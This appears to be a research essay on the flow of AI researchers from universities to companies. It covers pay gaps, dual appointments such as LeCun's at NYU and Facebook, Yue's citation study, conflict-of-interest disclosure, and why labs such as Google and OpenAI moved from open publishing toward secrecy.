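Stanford HAI thinks these numbers are evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. They are some evidence, but they cover only a few hundred people a year and don't separate permanent academic posts from temporary ones. Universities may also have gained graduates because companies did not expand their hiring as the supply of PhDs grew. If so, the change is weak evidence of what graduates would prefer.

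Data on computing as a whole also show little recent change. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* follows 63 academic units that responded to its annual survey every year from 2020 to 2025. Two other studies go back further. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matches 150,000 published computer scientists to their online career profiles. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US payroll records.

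| Group | Source | Earlier share in industry | Later share in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, North America | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs, United States and Canada | Stanford HAI | 77% (2022) | 65% (2024) |
| New computing PhDs, United States | CRA | 60% (2020) | 61% (2025) |
| Published computer scientists with PhDs, three years after graduating | Miserocchi and colleagues | 39% (class of 2005) | 53% (class of 2020) |
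| Published AI researchers at all career stages, United States | Akcigit and colleagues | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |

The rows in the table are not directly comparable. Akcigit and colleagues, for example, count every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals. But most of the change in the table happened before 2020. Even at 65%, companies hire most new AI PhDs, so a falling share does not mean that universities are catching up in total numbers.

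The competition is strongest for the most prestigious jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the share of PhD graduates on the tenure track three years after graduating fell from 26% for the class of 2005 to 15% for the class of 2020, while the share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

### How much more companies pay

Payroll records give a better picture of pay than news reports about a few stars. Akcigit and colleagues found that an AI researcher near the top 1% of earners in industry made about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Near the top 1% in academia, pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. These figures leave out unexercised share options and capital gains, so they probably understate the best company pay. They also predate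 ChatGPT. Schneier on Security mentions a later report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

Most researchers earn far less than this. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages include some doctoral students, so the difference for professors is probably smaller. A fairer comparison is between people who left a university for industry and those who moved to another university. Those who went to industry ended up with earnings 63% higher, relative to the other group. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

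Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, so they could not tell whether researchers left for higher pay or for computing power. The payroll study offers a clue. Before 2017, about 2.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to large, long-established companies each year, and a similar share moved to other firms. Afterwards, the rate for the large companies rose to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed the same.

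Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the 2017 Transformer paper, because the design it introduced improved greatly with more data and compute, and large companies could supply both. The timing fits, but these companies were also rich and growing, and would probably have hired more researchers anyway.

Access to the newest models may now also attract researchers to companies. Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. The median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. A professor who wants to study such systems, or just to work at the same speed, has a reason besides salary to join a company.

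### Which researchers leave

Jurowetzki and colleagues used the affiliations on papers from 2000 to 2020 to trace the careers of about 60,700 AI researchers. Around 8% moved from a university to a company. Researchers who had published on deep learning, the method behind modern language models, were about 1.8 times as likely to make this move in a given year as comparable colleagues. Adjusting for citations reduced the figure to about 1.2, which suggests that companies wanted these people largely because their work was influential. Top universities were the most affected, with a quarter of all job moves from the five highest-ranked institutions going to industry.

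A later study by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. In a result quoted by Schneier on Security, researchers about five years into their careers, with work among the most cited, were 100 times more likely to move the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio comes from a statistical model, compares two very different groups, and does not give either group's absolute chance of moving. If one veteran in 10,000 moved each year, for example, a hundredfold increase would mean that one in 100 of the younger researchers did.

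Companies may seek these people out, or ambitious young researchers may simply prefer companies. To examine this, Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and decisions on borderline papers depend partly on luck. (In a repeat review at NeurIPS in 2014, different reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the conference had accepted.) The team could therefore compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and career histories.

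Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six large companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Since accepted and rejected authors should have had similar tastes, the difference is good evidence that companies recruit based on publications. It is not conclusive, because editors may have noticed qualities in the accepted papers that the scores didn't reflect. Acceptance made male students more likely to join a large company and female students more likely to get a tenure-track job.

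### What happens to their research and their students

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to companies, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than would be expected from their earlier record and the experience of people who changed universities. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base. Their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by six percentage points.

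Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company group had published about 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. The team estimates that these moves reduce the number of publicly available AI papers by about 1,050 a year. It cautions that researchers may try to attract an employer by publishing unusually heavily just before a move, which would exaggerate the fall.

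The evidence on quality is mixed. In the 2021 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, researchers who moved to companies at first gained in citation rank over similar academics, then lost that advantage over about ten years. The 2025 study found that both novelty and impact tended to fall after a move. Miserocchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who joined large companies produced more of the most highly cited AI papers, though they published less overall. Companies may approve only a few strong papers for publication, or their names and resources may help their papers attract attention.

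Studies that rely on papers alone can detect a move only when the researcher publishes under the new affiliation, so they miss anyone who joins a company and stops publishing. Payroll records include these people, which is a good reason to trust them more on how many researchers leave and how much they publish afterwards.

Professors' moves to industry may also harm students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. They found that students at the affected universities later started fewer AI companies and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the departing professors had tenure, worked on deep learning or came from top universities. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the founders had learned less about AI. They measured one kind of harm to students and did not weigh it against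 what the professors achieved at their new employers, or against the help that professors in companies can give former students.

### Why some researchers stay

Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, chose not to join an AI company. They warn that as companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Their public-interest argument is probably most persuasive to people who study the effects of AI. A researcher who wants to train very large models has less to gain from staying at a university.

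Researchers evidently value the freedom to publish too. Schneier on Security reports that companies which let researchers publish can hire them for roughly 20% less than companies which forbid it. But that freedom is perhaps not enough to keep researchers at a university. With a 63% premium in industry, staying in academia costs about 39% of the industry salary, nearly twice the 20% discount. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different groups. Universities have to offer something more, such as tenure, teaching or a free choice of subject.

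Plenty of AI research needs little compute. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic work is more varied than company research, and Hao and colleagues found that the median paper on foundation models reported using only four GPUs. Some researchers hold jobs at both a company and a university. Others move from companies to universities, although Jurowetzki and colleagues found that more moved the other way.

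### Can public compute close the gap?

Governments can try to supply one of the missing inputs by buying computers for researchers to share. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend this and point to two programmes, the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024, offering time on government supercomputers and on services that companies donated. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million in computing and software. The two gifts together would cover only a fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that one leading model costs.

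The full version of NAIRR would be much larger. In 2023 the task force that designed it proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That might pay for about one leading model a year if the government spent it on nothing else.

Europe's public machines allow a more direct comparison. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest part of the British programme when it opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. JUPITER in Germany, which the European Union helped to pay for, has about 24,000 of the same type. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025, would take:

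- about a year and a half on the whole of Isambard-AI;
- about four months on the whole of JUPITER.

Europe therefore has enough public hardware to train a model on the scale of 2025's largest, but only by turning away every other user for months. The estimate also leaves out failed training runs, smaller experiments and post-training. Companies' newer runs are likely to be larger.

The same machines seem to have ample capacity for ordinary academic work. Isambard-AI could run more than 1,300 projects at once if each used four chips. Public compute can also support models well below the frontier. In Switzerland, two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built a language model called Apertus and released its weights, code and data, along with a description of how they made it. They wanted a trustworthy model for business and public administration that respects data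 licences and includes local European languages, and did not try to compete with the leading companies.

Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize research that companies are likely to neglect, such as independent study of large models, safety, and tools for rare languages or tropical diseases. This seems a better use of a limited budget than trying to keep up with the most advanced models. Jurowetzki and colleagues similarly doubt that public institutes should try to copy companies' cloud infrastructure.

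China may be an exception to the general pattern. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry, with government-sponsored laboratories providing unusually strong funding and compute. A government elsewhere that wanted to follow this example would have to pay for both chips and engineers who can keep a large training run going, and it would have to compete with companies to recruit those engineers.

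## What happens when a professor also works for a company?

Professors can join a company without giving up their university post. Some hold a dual appointment, working for both at the same time, as Jared Kaplan's two affiliations suggest he did. Others take leave, advise a company for a few days a month, or start their own. Their contracts, which are mostly private, determine who owns the results, who can block a paper's publication and who looks after the students.

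### The main arrangements

The usual terms are roughly as follows, though a contract can change any of them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the work | Who approves publication | Who supervises students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split post | Each employer owns what the professor does for it; joint projects need a separate agreement | The company, for its own projects | The professor, in the university's share of the week |
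| Leave of absence | Normally the company | The company | Colleagues, or the professor informally |
| Visiting or consulting role | The company owns the work it pays for | The company, for anything that uses its confidential information | The professor, as before |
| Founding a company while keeping a chair | The start-up owns what it develops; the university often owns earlier inventions and licenses them | The founders, for the company's work | The professor, sometimes with a colleague to watch for conflicts |

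Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, gives the example of Joelle Pineau, who was a professor at McGill University while she helped to run Facebook's AI research. She gave up teaching but spent half her time on university research, often in healthcare and with funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei. Yue's conversations with AI researchers suggest that people with both kinds of job carefully track which project belongs to which employer, because they worry that the company will interfere with their university work.

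The university may receive money as well. When DeepMind recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of them remained Oxford professors and Google, DeepMind's owner, gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum", Matthews reported in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (2018). Matthews also asked whether DeepMind restricted what its part-time professors could publish. A spokeswoman said the company did not influence whom they worked with elsewhere, but did not answer the question about publishing.

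A professor on leave usually works full time for the company, under the same rules as other staff, and keeps the right to return. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek recently made this move to Anthropic, the economist Alexander Imas to Google, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to OpenAI. Sarah Soule, the dean of the Stanford business school where Jones teaches, worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

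Some professors who take leave to work at a company don't return to their universities. The philosopher Ben Levinstein was on leave from the University of Illinois at Anthropic and decided to stay there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join AI companies on sabbatical to remain in industry, because it would be hard to give up a company's resources and return to students with very little equipment. His prediction appears in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. This is one professor's guess, and some people move the other way. In 2018 Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he lost 10 to 15 of his roughly 200 academics to industry each year and gained about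 five from it.

Academics who join a company may also be unable to publish what they write there. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. However, he chairs a political group that Anthropic backs, so he is not obviously hostile to the industry.

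Many American universities let professors consult for about one day a week. Even a short visit to a company can affect who owns an invention. Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford, had agreed to assign his future inventions to the university. He then went to the company Cetus to learn a method of copying DNA, and signed a visitor's form that assigned his resulting inventions to Cetus. The form took effect at once, while his agreement with Stanford only promised a later assignment. Back at Stanford, he helped develop an HIV test. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus's business, over patents on the test. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal funding for the research did not automatically make Stanford the owner, and Roche kept its share of the rights.

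Outside roles can also cause conflicts within the university. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that Stubbs was stepping down as an adviser on generative AI, a role in which he had helped staff and students get access to models including Anthropic's Claude. He remains on a faculty committee on generative AI. He would have a clear conflict if the committee discussed whether Harvard should keep using Claude, although the trust's job is to oversee Anthropic and the company says its trustees have no financial stake in it.

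Professors who found companies have to settle what the university can claim. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up that grew out of his University of Toronto laboratory, and joined Google with two of his graduate students, as Akcigit and colleagues recount. Some universities make such deals harder. An investor told Matthews about a doctoral student who had given the university half the shares in a new company. The company struggled to raise its first money until the university cut its stake to 10%. A professor with shares in a start-up also has a reason to steer students towards problems that would help the company.

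### Yann LeCun at New York University and Facebook

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has combined a chair at New York University with a job at Facebook and later with a start-up. Facebook hired him in December 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and he stayed at the university part-time. In 2018, as Facebook's chief AI scientist, he spent 80% of his time at the company, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*.

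That left NYU with the equivalent of one day a week. LeCun still taught a graduate course on deep learning there with Alfredo Canziani in 2020 and 2021, and they put the lectures online for anyone to watch, although watching lectures doesn't replace having a supervisor.

He also kept considerable freedom to speak. He argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while his employer, by then renamed Meta, was spending heavily on them. A less famous researcher, or one without a professorship to return to, might not have felt as free to disagree publicly.

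LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 but kept his NYU professorship. He started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Daily AI Bites (2026). As a founder, he probably has more say over what the company publishes than he had at Meta, but he also has more to lose if a competitor benefits from the published work.

### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

Facebook wanted more professors to work as LeCun did, and called the model "dual affiliation". By 2018 it had hired at least a dozen AI researchers under this model. It said it avoided taking too many from any one department. Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, three professors of computer science, replied that summer with a blog post called *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research and innovation.

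Students would be harmed mainly by having less of their supervisor's time. A supervisor who is on campus one day a week may not be there when an experiment fails. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked for DeepMind, said the main attraction of his joint post was the chance to do research full time "without the drain of other academic duties". Somebody else at the university then has to take on those duties, or the students have to do without.

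Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who joined Facebook in 2018, spent most of his time at the company but continued to advise students at Berkeley. He told Axios that he did not feel guilty because he had paid his dues to academia. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that his students were as well off as before. A better defense of the arrangement is that a supervisor inside a company can offer students useful contacts and a close view of current problems. Moore also pointed out that company researchers get excited about having one intern for the summer, while professors work with five to ten graduate students. A professor who values working with that many students has a reason to keep a university post and look after them.

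The effect on students depends heavily on what the professor would otherwise have done. NYU students would have lost LeCun's course and supervision if he had left altogether, but they would have had five days of his week instead of one if he had stayed full time. Universities rarely know whether a professor who is refused a dual appointment would leave or stay full time, and professors with outside offers have a strong incentive to suggest they would leave.

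The critics worried about who chooses the research questions. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Axios that a university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might want to know whether people who post sad things use its product for longer. Malik replied that researchers at Facebook set their own agendas, could publish results that reflected badly on the company, and spent less time applying for grants. His account is first-hand, but he was a new and very senior employee, and the company had good reasons to treat him well.

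The argument about innovation is harder to test. A professor who works for one large company may be less willing to help its competitors or start one. But Moore told Matthews that a big company can be the best way to get a new tool to millions of people. LeCun eventually started a company, but only when he left Meta.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that professors split their time equally between university and company instead of giving the company 80%. Students would see more of their supervisors, but the company could still decide what happened to its half of the research. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for endowed chairs, fellowships and grants, although these create financial ties of their own. The Max Planck Society, Germany's large network of research institutes, refused to allow joint appointments. Its president told Matthews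 that the society wanted to set its own rules and rely on its own ethics councils. This protects the institutes' independence, but they could lose researchers who want to do both jobs.

### Do professors write more influential papers with companies?

Daniel Yue, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, used people with dual appointments to test whether companies help or hinder science. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations within five years, compared with 38 for other papers. Companies may have hired better researchers, which could explain the gap, so Yue compared the same people's work in academia and in industry.

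He began with a model in which a researcher has several project ideas, each with a scientific value, S, and a value to the company, F. The researcher picks the idea with the highest S at a university and the one with the highest F at a company. The quality of the finished paper is R × S, where R stands for resources such as data, computers and engineers. R is 1 at a university and may be higher at a company.

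Suppose a researcher has two ideas. Idea A has a scientific value of 10 and a company value of 4. Idea B has a scientific value of 7 and a company value of 9.

- At a university, the researcher picks A and writes a paper of quality 10.
- At a company where R is 1.2, the researcher picks B and writes a paper of quality 8.4.
- At a company where R is 2, the researcher still picks B, but the paper's quality is 14.

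The company paper is better only if R is above 10/7, or about 1.43. If A had also been the more valuable idea for the company, the researcher would have lost nothing by working there, and the richer company would have produced a paper of quality 20. Yue therefore expected company work to benefit the very best papers most.

His example is Hinton's work at Google on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had proposed the basic idea almost a decade earlier. Google had a commercial reason to want smaller models, and Hinton's team used the company's private speech and image data to show that the method worked for large neural networks. The conference they submitted the paper to rejected it, but researchers had cited it more than 14,000 times by May 2023.

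The model also predicts that richer companies will help more and that company papers will be on more commercial topics. Yue admits that neither prediction is surprising, since both follow almost directly from his assumptions. The average result could not have refuted the model either, because a gain would suggest that R is large and a loss would suggest that it is small.

For the test, Yue found 3,965 researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper. He collected everything they published in the years they did this, and compared each person's papers within the same year. In 2018, for example, Pineau worked with industry colleagues on *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, and with university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair. Yue measured the company's share of the affiliations on each paper, and adjusted for the university and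 the co-authors' experience. The data contain 77,847 entries, counting a paper twice if two of these researchers wrote it. The citation results use the 47,411 entries published before 2018, which had five years to collect citations.

| Comparison | Papers with company involvement, relative to papers without |
|---|---|
| Average citations at leading AI conferences, unadjusted | 202% more |
| Average citations for people with dual affiliations, unadjusted | 71% more |
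| Citations relative to the field, same person and year | 12% to 44% more |
| Chance of being in the top 5% by citations, same person and year | 54% higher |
| Chance of being in the top 1% by citations, same person and year | 64% higher |
| Chance of being classified as medicine, same person and year | 53% lower |
| Chance of being classified as biochemistry, same person and year | 74% lower |

The lower half of the table compares papers with only company affiliations to papers with only university affiliations. Most of the citation gap disappears when the comparison is between papers by the same person, so company papers seem to get more citations largely because companies attract people who are already successful. The remaining gain is 12% with a statistical method that limits the influence of a few extremely successful papers, 27% with a simple average and 44% with a method that gives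 those papers more weight. In raw rather than field-adjusted citations, the simple average gain was about five citations, which was too uncertain to rule out zero.

The gain was larger at companies that published more AI research, which Yue uses as a rough measure of their resources. Over 20 companies, including Tencent and Baidu, contributed to the gain, so Google alone does not explain it. The same researchers wrote more about computer science and less about medicine, biochemistry and physics when they worked with company teams, which also fits the model. Yue concludes that governments should direct research support to subjects that companies neglect, because general support for AI might replace company money.

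### What Yue's results can and can't show

Yue's design accounts well for companies hiring unusually successful people. It does not fully explain why the same person's company papers attract more citations, and Yue says the main result is a correlation, not a measured effect of company involvement.

Researchers choose which team gets which idea. If they take their most promising ideas to the company, its papers will do better even if the company adds nothing. Yue thinks they would do this only because the company's resources make those ideas more valuable, which would support his explanation. For papers written with earlier collaborators, where the team was probably not formed for one particular idea, he found that the gain fell only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.75%. This is useful evidence, but researchers may favour the company for other reasons. It may pay more, expect more, or own ideas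 that arise during working hours.

A professor who spends four days a week at a company may also do much of the work on the company's papers and leave the university papers largely to students. The company papers would then do better by comparison because the university papers had suffered. Recht, Forsyth and Efros would expect this, and Yue's comparison can't separate this effect from a benefit of company resources.

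Fame is another possible cause. Yue notes that researchers' citations rise by about 30% when they win a prestigious award from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Earlier work attributed this rise to status. A famous company's name and publicity could plausibly produce a similar gain without improving the science.

The evidence that companies help the best papers most is weaker than it looks. In one test, Yue found a gain of 10% in the middle of the citation range and 16% near the top. But he added 1 to each citation score before taking its logarithm, which makes gains on little-cited papers look smaller. A uniform 20% rise would then look like about 10% for a paper with an average score and 16% for one with six times the average. The figures for the top 5% and top 1% avoid this problem. Yue calculates that a uniform gain would raise the chance of reaching those groups by 22% and 41%, well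 below the 54% and 64% he observed. But the 22% is probably too low, because his equivalent figure for the top 10% is 29%, and the percentage should increase towards the top. The 64% is also very uncertain, since few papers reach the top 1%.

Researchers who join companies tend to publish less, so their overall influence can fall even if each paper is cited more. If they wrote 46% fewer AI papers, as Miserocchi and colleagues found at large companies, and each paper received 44% more citations, their total citations would be about 22% lower. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different groups and a part-time professor's output may fall less than that of someone who leaves academia completely. The drop in output may help explain why *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reached a gloomier conclusion about people who moved.

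The data exclude papers that a company withholds. Yue doubts that this could explain the gain, because companies are more likely to block a paper for commercial reasons than for being weak. But a company that protects its reputation may also discourage weak papers, which would raise the average quality of those it publishes. And if it withholds its best commercial ideas, citation data won't capture some of the loss to science.

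Most of the researchers also listed a dual affiliation in only one year. Some may have been visitors, or people changing jobs who listed both their old and new employers, so the results may not apply well to an arrangement as long as LeCun's.

Citations do not measure openness either, because other researchers can cite a paper often without having access to its data, code or model. Yue's citation data end in 2017, when Google and Facebook let their researchers publish much of their work, while Apple and Amazon usually did not. The results therefore come mainly from companies that were willing to publish, so they are a poor guide to what a professor can contribute to public science at a company that publishes little.

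Yue's October 2023 draft seems to be the latest public version. In August 2024, Yue (2024) still listed the paper on his CV as in preparation for the journal *Management Science*.

### Rules on declaring company ties

Universities often require staff to report outside work. Harvard Medical School makes its faculty disclose all outside employment, paid or unpaid, including many honorary and visiting posts at other universities. These reports help administrators spot conflicts of interest, but they go into an internal system that readers of a professor's papers don't normally see.

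Readers depend on conferences and journals for information about professors' ties to companies, but some venues ask for much less than NeurIPS does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that in social media research, even journals with strict disclosure rules miss many ties.

Most rules also focus on money, but for a dual appointment it matters just as much whether the company could have stopped the paper. A professor paid by a company may have written a paper entirely at the university, without company approval, while an unpaid visitor may have signed an agreement that lets the company review anything based on its data. A short statement of who approved the paper would help readers tell these cases apart.

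Some ties are difficult to declare. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his former office floor at MIT had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. A form that covers the past three years cannot record a job that someone hopes to get. Moore admitted that university leaders face a similar pressure. He said it made little business sense to complain in public about a company that had annoyed him, because doing so could damage a larger relationship.

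In July 2026 Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while on leave from Stanford and working for Anthropic. The company said he served as an independent expert. His advice may well be independent, but people who know him only as a Stanford professor would want to know who currently pays him.

In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter about their colleagues' ties to AI companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a critical essay on the letter, reports that the letter gathered more than 150 signatures within days. The letter asks philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to the industry, including close personal relationships with company employees. It also asks for disclosures on papers already published, and recommends disclosure for all externally funded research.

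According to the essay, who paid for a philosophical argument still matters when readers can judge the argument for themselves, because they cannot see which questions the author decided not to ask, or which strong objections the author dealt with in a sentence. A company could also influence the debate by funding philosophers who sincerely hold views that suit it. Each paper might be sound, but those views would appear more often than they otherwise would. This is a good reason for disclosure even if nobody has behaved badly.

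The essay nevertheless finds little evidence that AI companies have captured philosophy. Most philosophical work on AI is critical of it, and the essay suggests that critical papers are easier to publish. It also argues that large charitable funders, such as the Mellon Foundation, influence the humanities more than Google does. These points may be true of the field as a whole, but a declaration is still just as useful to someone reading a single paper.

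The essay's objections to the details are stronger. A rule about close personal relationships would require authors to publish facts about their friends and partners, often for little benefit. Retroactive disclosure would apply a new standard to people who had followed the old one. Journals could reduce this problem by adding the missing information in a correction that doesn't imply misconduct.

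Another concern in the essay is that disclosure will lead to informal punishment, or to bans on authors with company funding. The letter invites journals and departments to consider going beyond disclosure, though it does not propose a ban. A ban would shut out authors such as Levinstein, who can describe from the inside how an AI company works.

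## Why did AI companies publish so much, and why do they now publish less?

Researchers at a company can have a public research career only if the company lets them publish. Most of the large AI laboratories allowed this during the 2010s, and they benefited commercially from it. Their interests changed as language models began to earn money.

### What a company gains by publishing

Many researchers want to publish, so a company that lets them can pay them less. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by studying biologists who had several job offers at the end of their postdocs. He compared the offers made to each person, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would make a comparison between people misleading. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower pay.

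Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates for *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014). Most preferred a job that allowed publishing, but they differed widely in how much pay they would give up to publish.

AI companies spent a decade attracting academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. DeepMind was especially attractive. Its staff were originally meant to do only research and not have to make money, one person told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to a count by the search company Zeta Alpha.

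Publishing also builds a company's reputation with customers and investors, and it brings in free help. After Google published the Transformer, researchers elsewhere found ways to make it run faster, which Google could then use. Giving away software can also set a standard. Google released TensorFlow, its tool for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Students learned on these tools, so recruits arrived already knowing how to use them. Publishing a method also gives some protection against patents, because a rival can't then obtain a valid patent on it.

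The main drawback of publishing is that competitors read the papers too, and this can come to outweigh the benefits, one of which is lower pay for researchers. Suppose a laboratory employs 300 researchers who would each cost $500,000 a year if they could not publish. If the right to publish lowers their pay by 20%, the company saves $30 million a year.

- With AI sales of $50 million a year, the company would have to lose 60% of them to competitors who used its papers before secrecy paid off.
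- With sales of $10 billion, it would have to lose only 0.3%.

Publication is all or nothing in the example, but a company can approve most papers and withhold the few that would help competitors most. It can also delay a paper, so that its authors eventually get credit but competitors get the method late. These compromises preserve much of the company's appeal to recruits, which is a good reason to expect selective rather than complete secrecy.

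### Why a patent did not protect the Transformer

The Transformer paper is the standard example of research that helped a company's competitors. Google published it in June 2017, and OpenAI announced its first GPT model, which used the design, a year later. Google also benefited, using Transformers to improve its search engine from 2019. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was also based on the Transformer, in November 2022, and Google then had to catch up.

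Google had patented some aspects of the technology, but "nobody pays Google for it", said Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta (quoted in 许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, China Science Daily). In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who co-wrote the *Science* article on industry's growing influence, says that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosing a technical advance.

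A drug patent can cover a particular molecule, which a competitor must copy exactly to sell the same medicine, but developers can more easily change the design of a neural network. OpenAI's GPT models, for instance, use only one of the original Transformer's two halves. Copying of a training method is also hard to prove, because the training takes place inside the competitor's data centre. A large technology company that sues another over patents can also expect a countersuit.

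Secrecy is therefore often the better protection, but it doesn't last. All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and they could take their general knowledge with them. If Google had withheld the paper, competitors would probably still have developed something similar, either independently or by hiring people who knew how. That might have taken them years, though, and even a few months' lead can be valuable in a fast-moving market.

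### OpenAI from its founding to GPT-4

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In its founding statement of December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that any patents would be shared with the world. They presented OpenAI's freedom from financial obligations as an advantage.

In January 2016 Sutskever wrote privately to his co-founders that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, which did not require sharing the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with co-founder Elon Musk. The email supports both Stern's account of why organisations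 publish and the view that OpenAI had thought about withholding research long before it had anything to sell.

OpenAI's public position also moved toward publishing less. In its 2018 charter, the company predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards.

The reports on three of its models show how disclosure changed.

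| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Training data | Described but not released | Described, with the share from each source, but not released | Described only as public and licensed data |
| Training compute | Not given | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld |
| Weights | Released in stages over nearly nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
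| Main reasons for withholding | Misuse | Misuse and the need for income | Competition and safety |

GPT-2 was the first well-known case of a company withholding a language model on safety grounds. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but kept back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

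Safety is a fairly believable explanation for OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. OpenAI had no product based on the model to protect, it said in advance what worried it, and it released the model after watching for misuse. Critics thought the danger exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. The delay also had a limited effect, since two Brown University students made their own version that August with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

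Commercial interests were stronger by the time of GPT-3. OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It sold access to GPT-3 through an online service, which it said would fund research and let it cut off customers who misused the model. Yet the GPT-3 paper was still very detailed, and gave more information about compute than the GPT-2 paper had.

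With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing key technical details. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the model's size, hardware, compute, data construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could not use the scaling law themselves.

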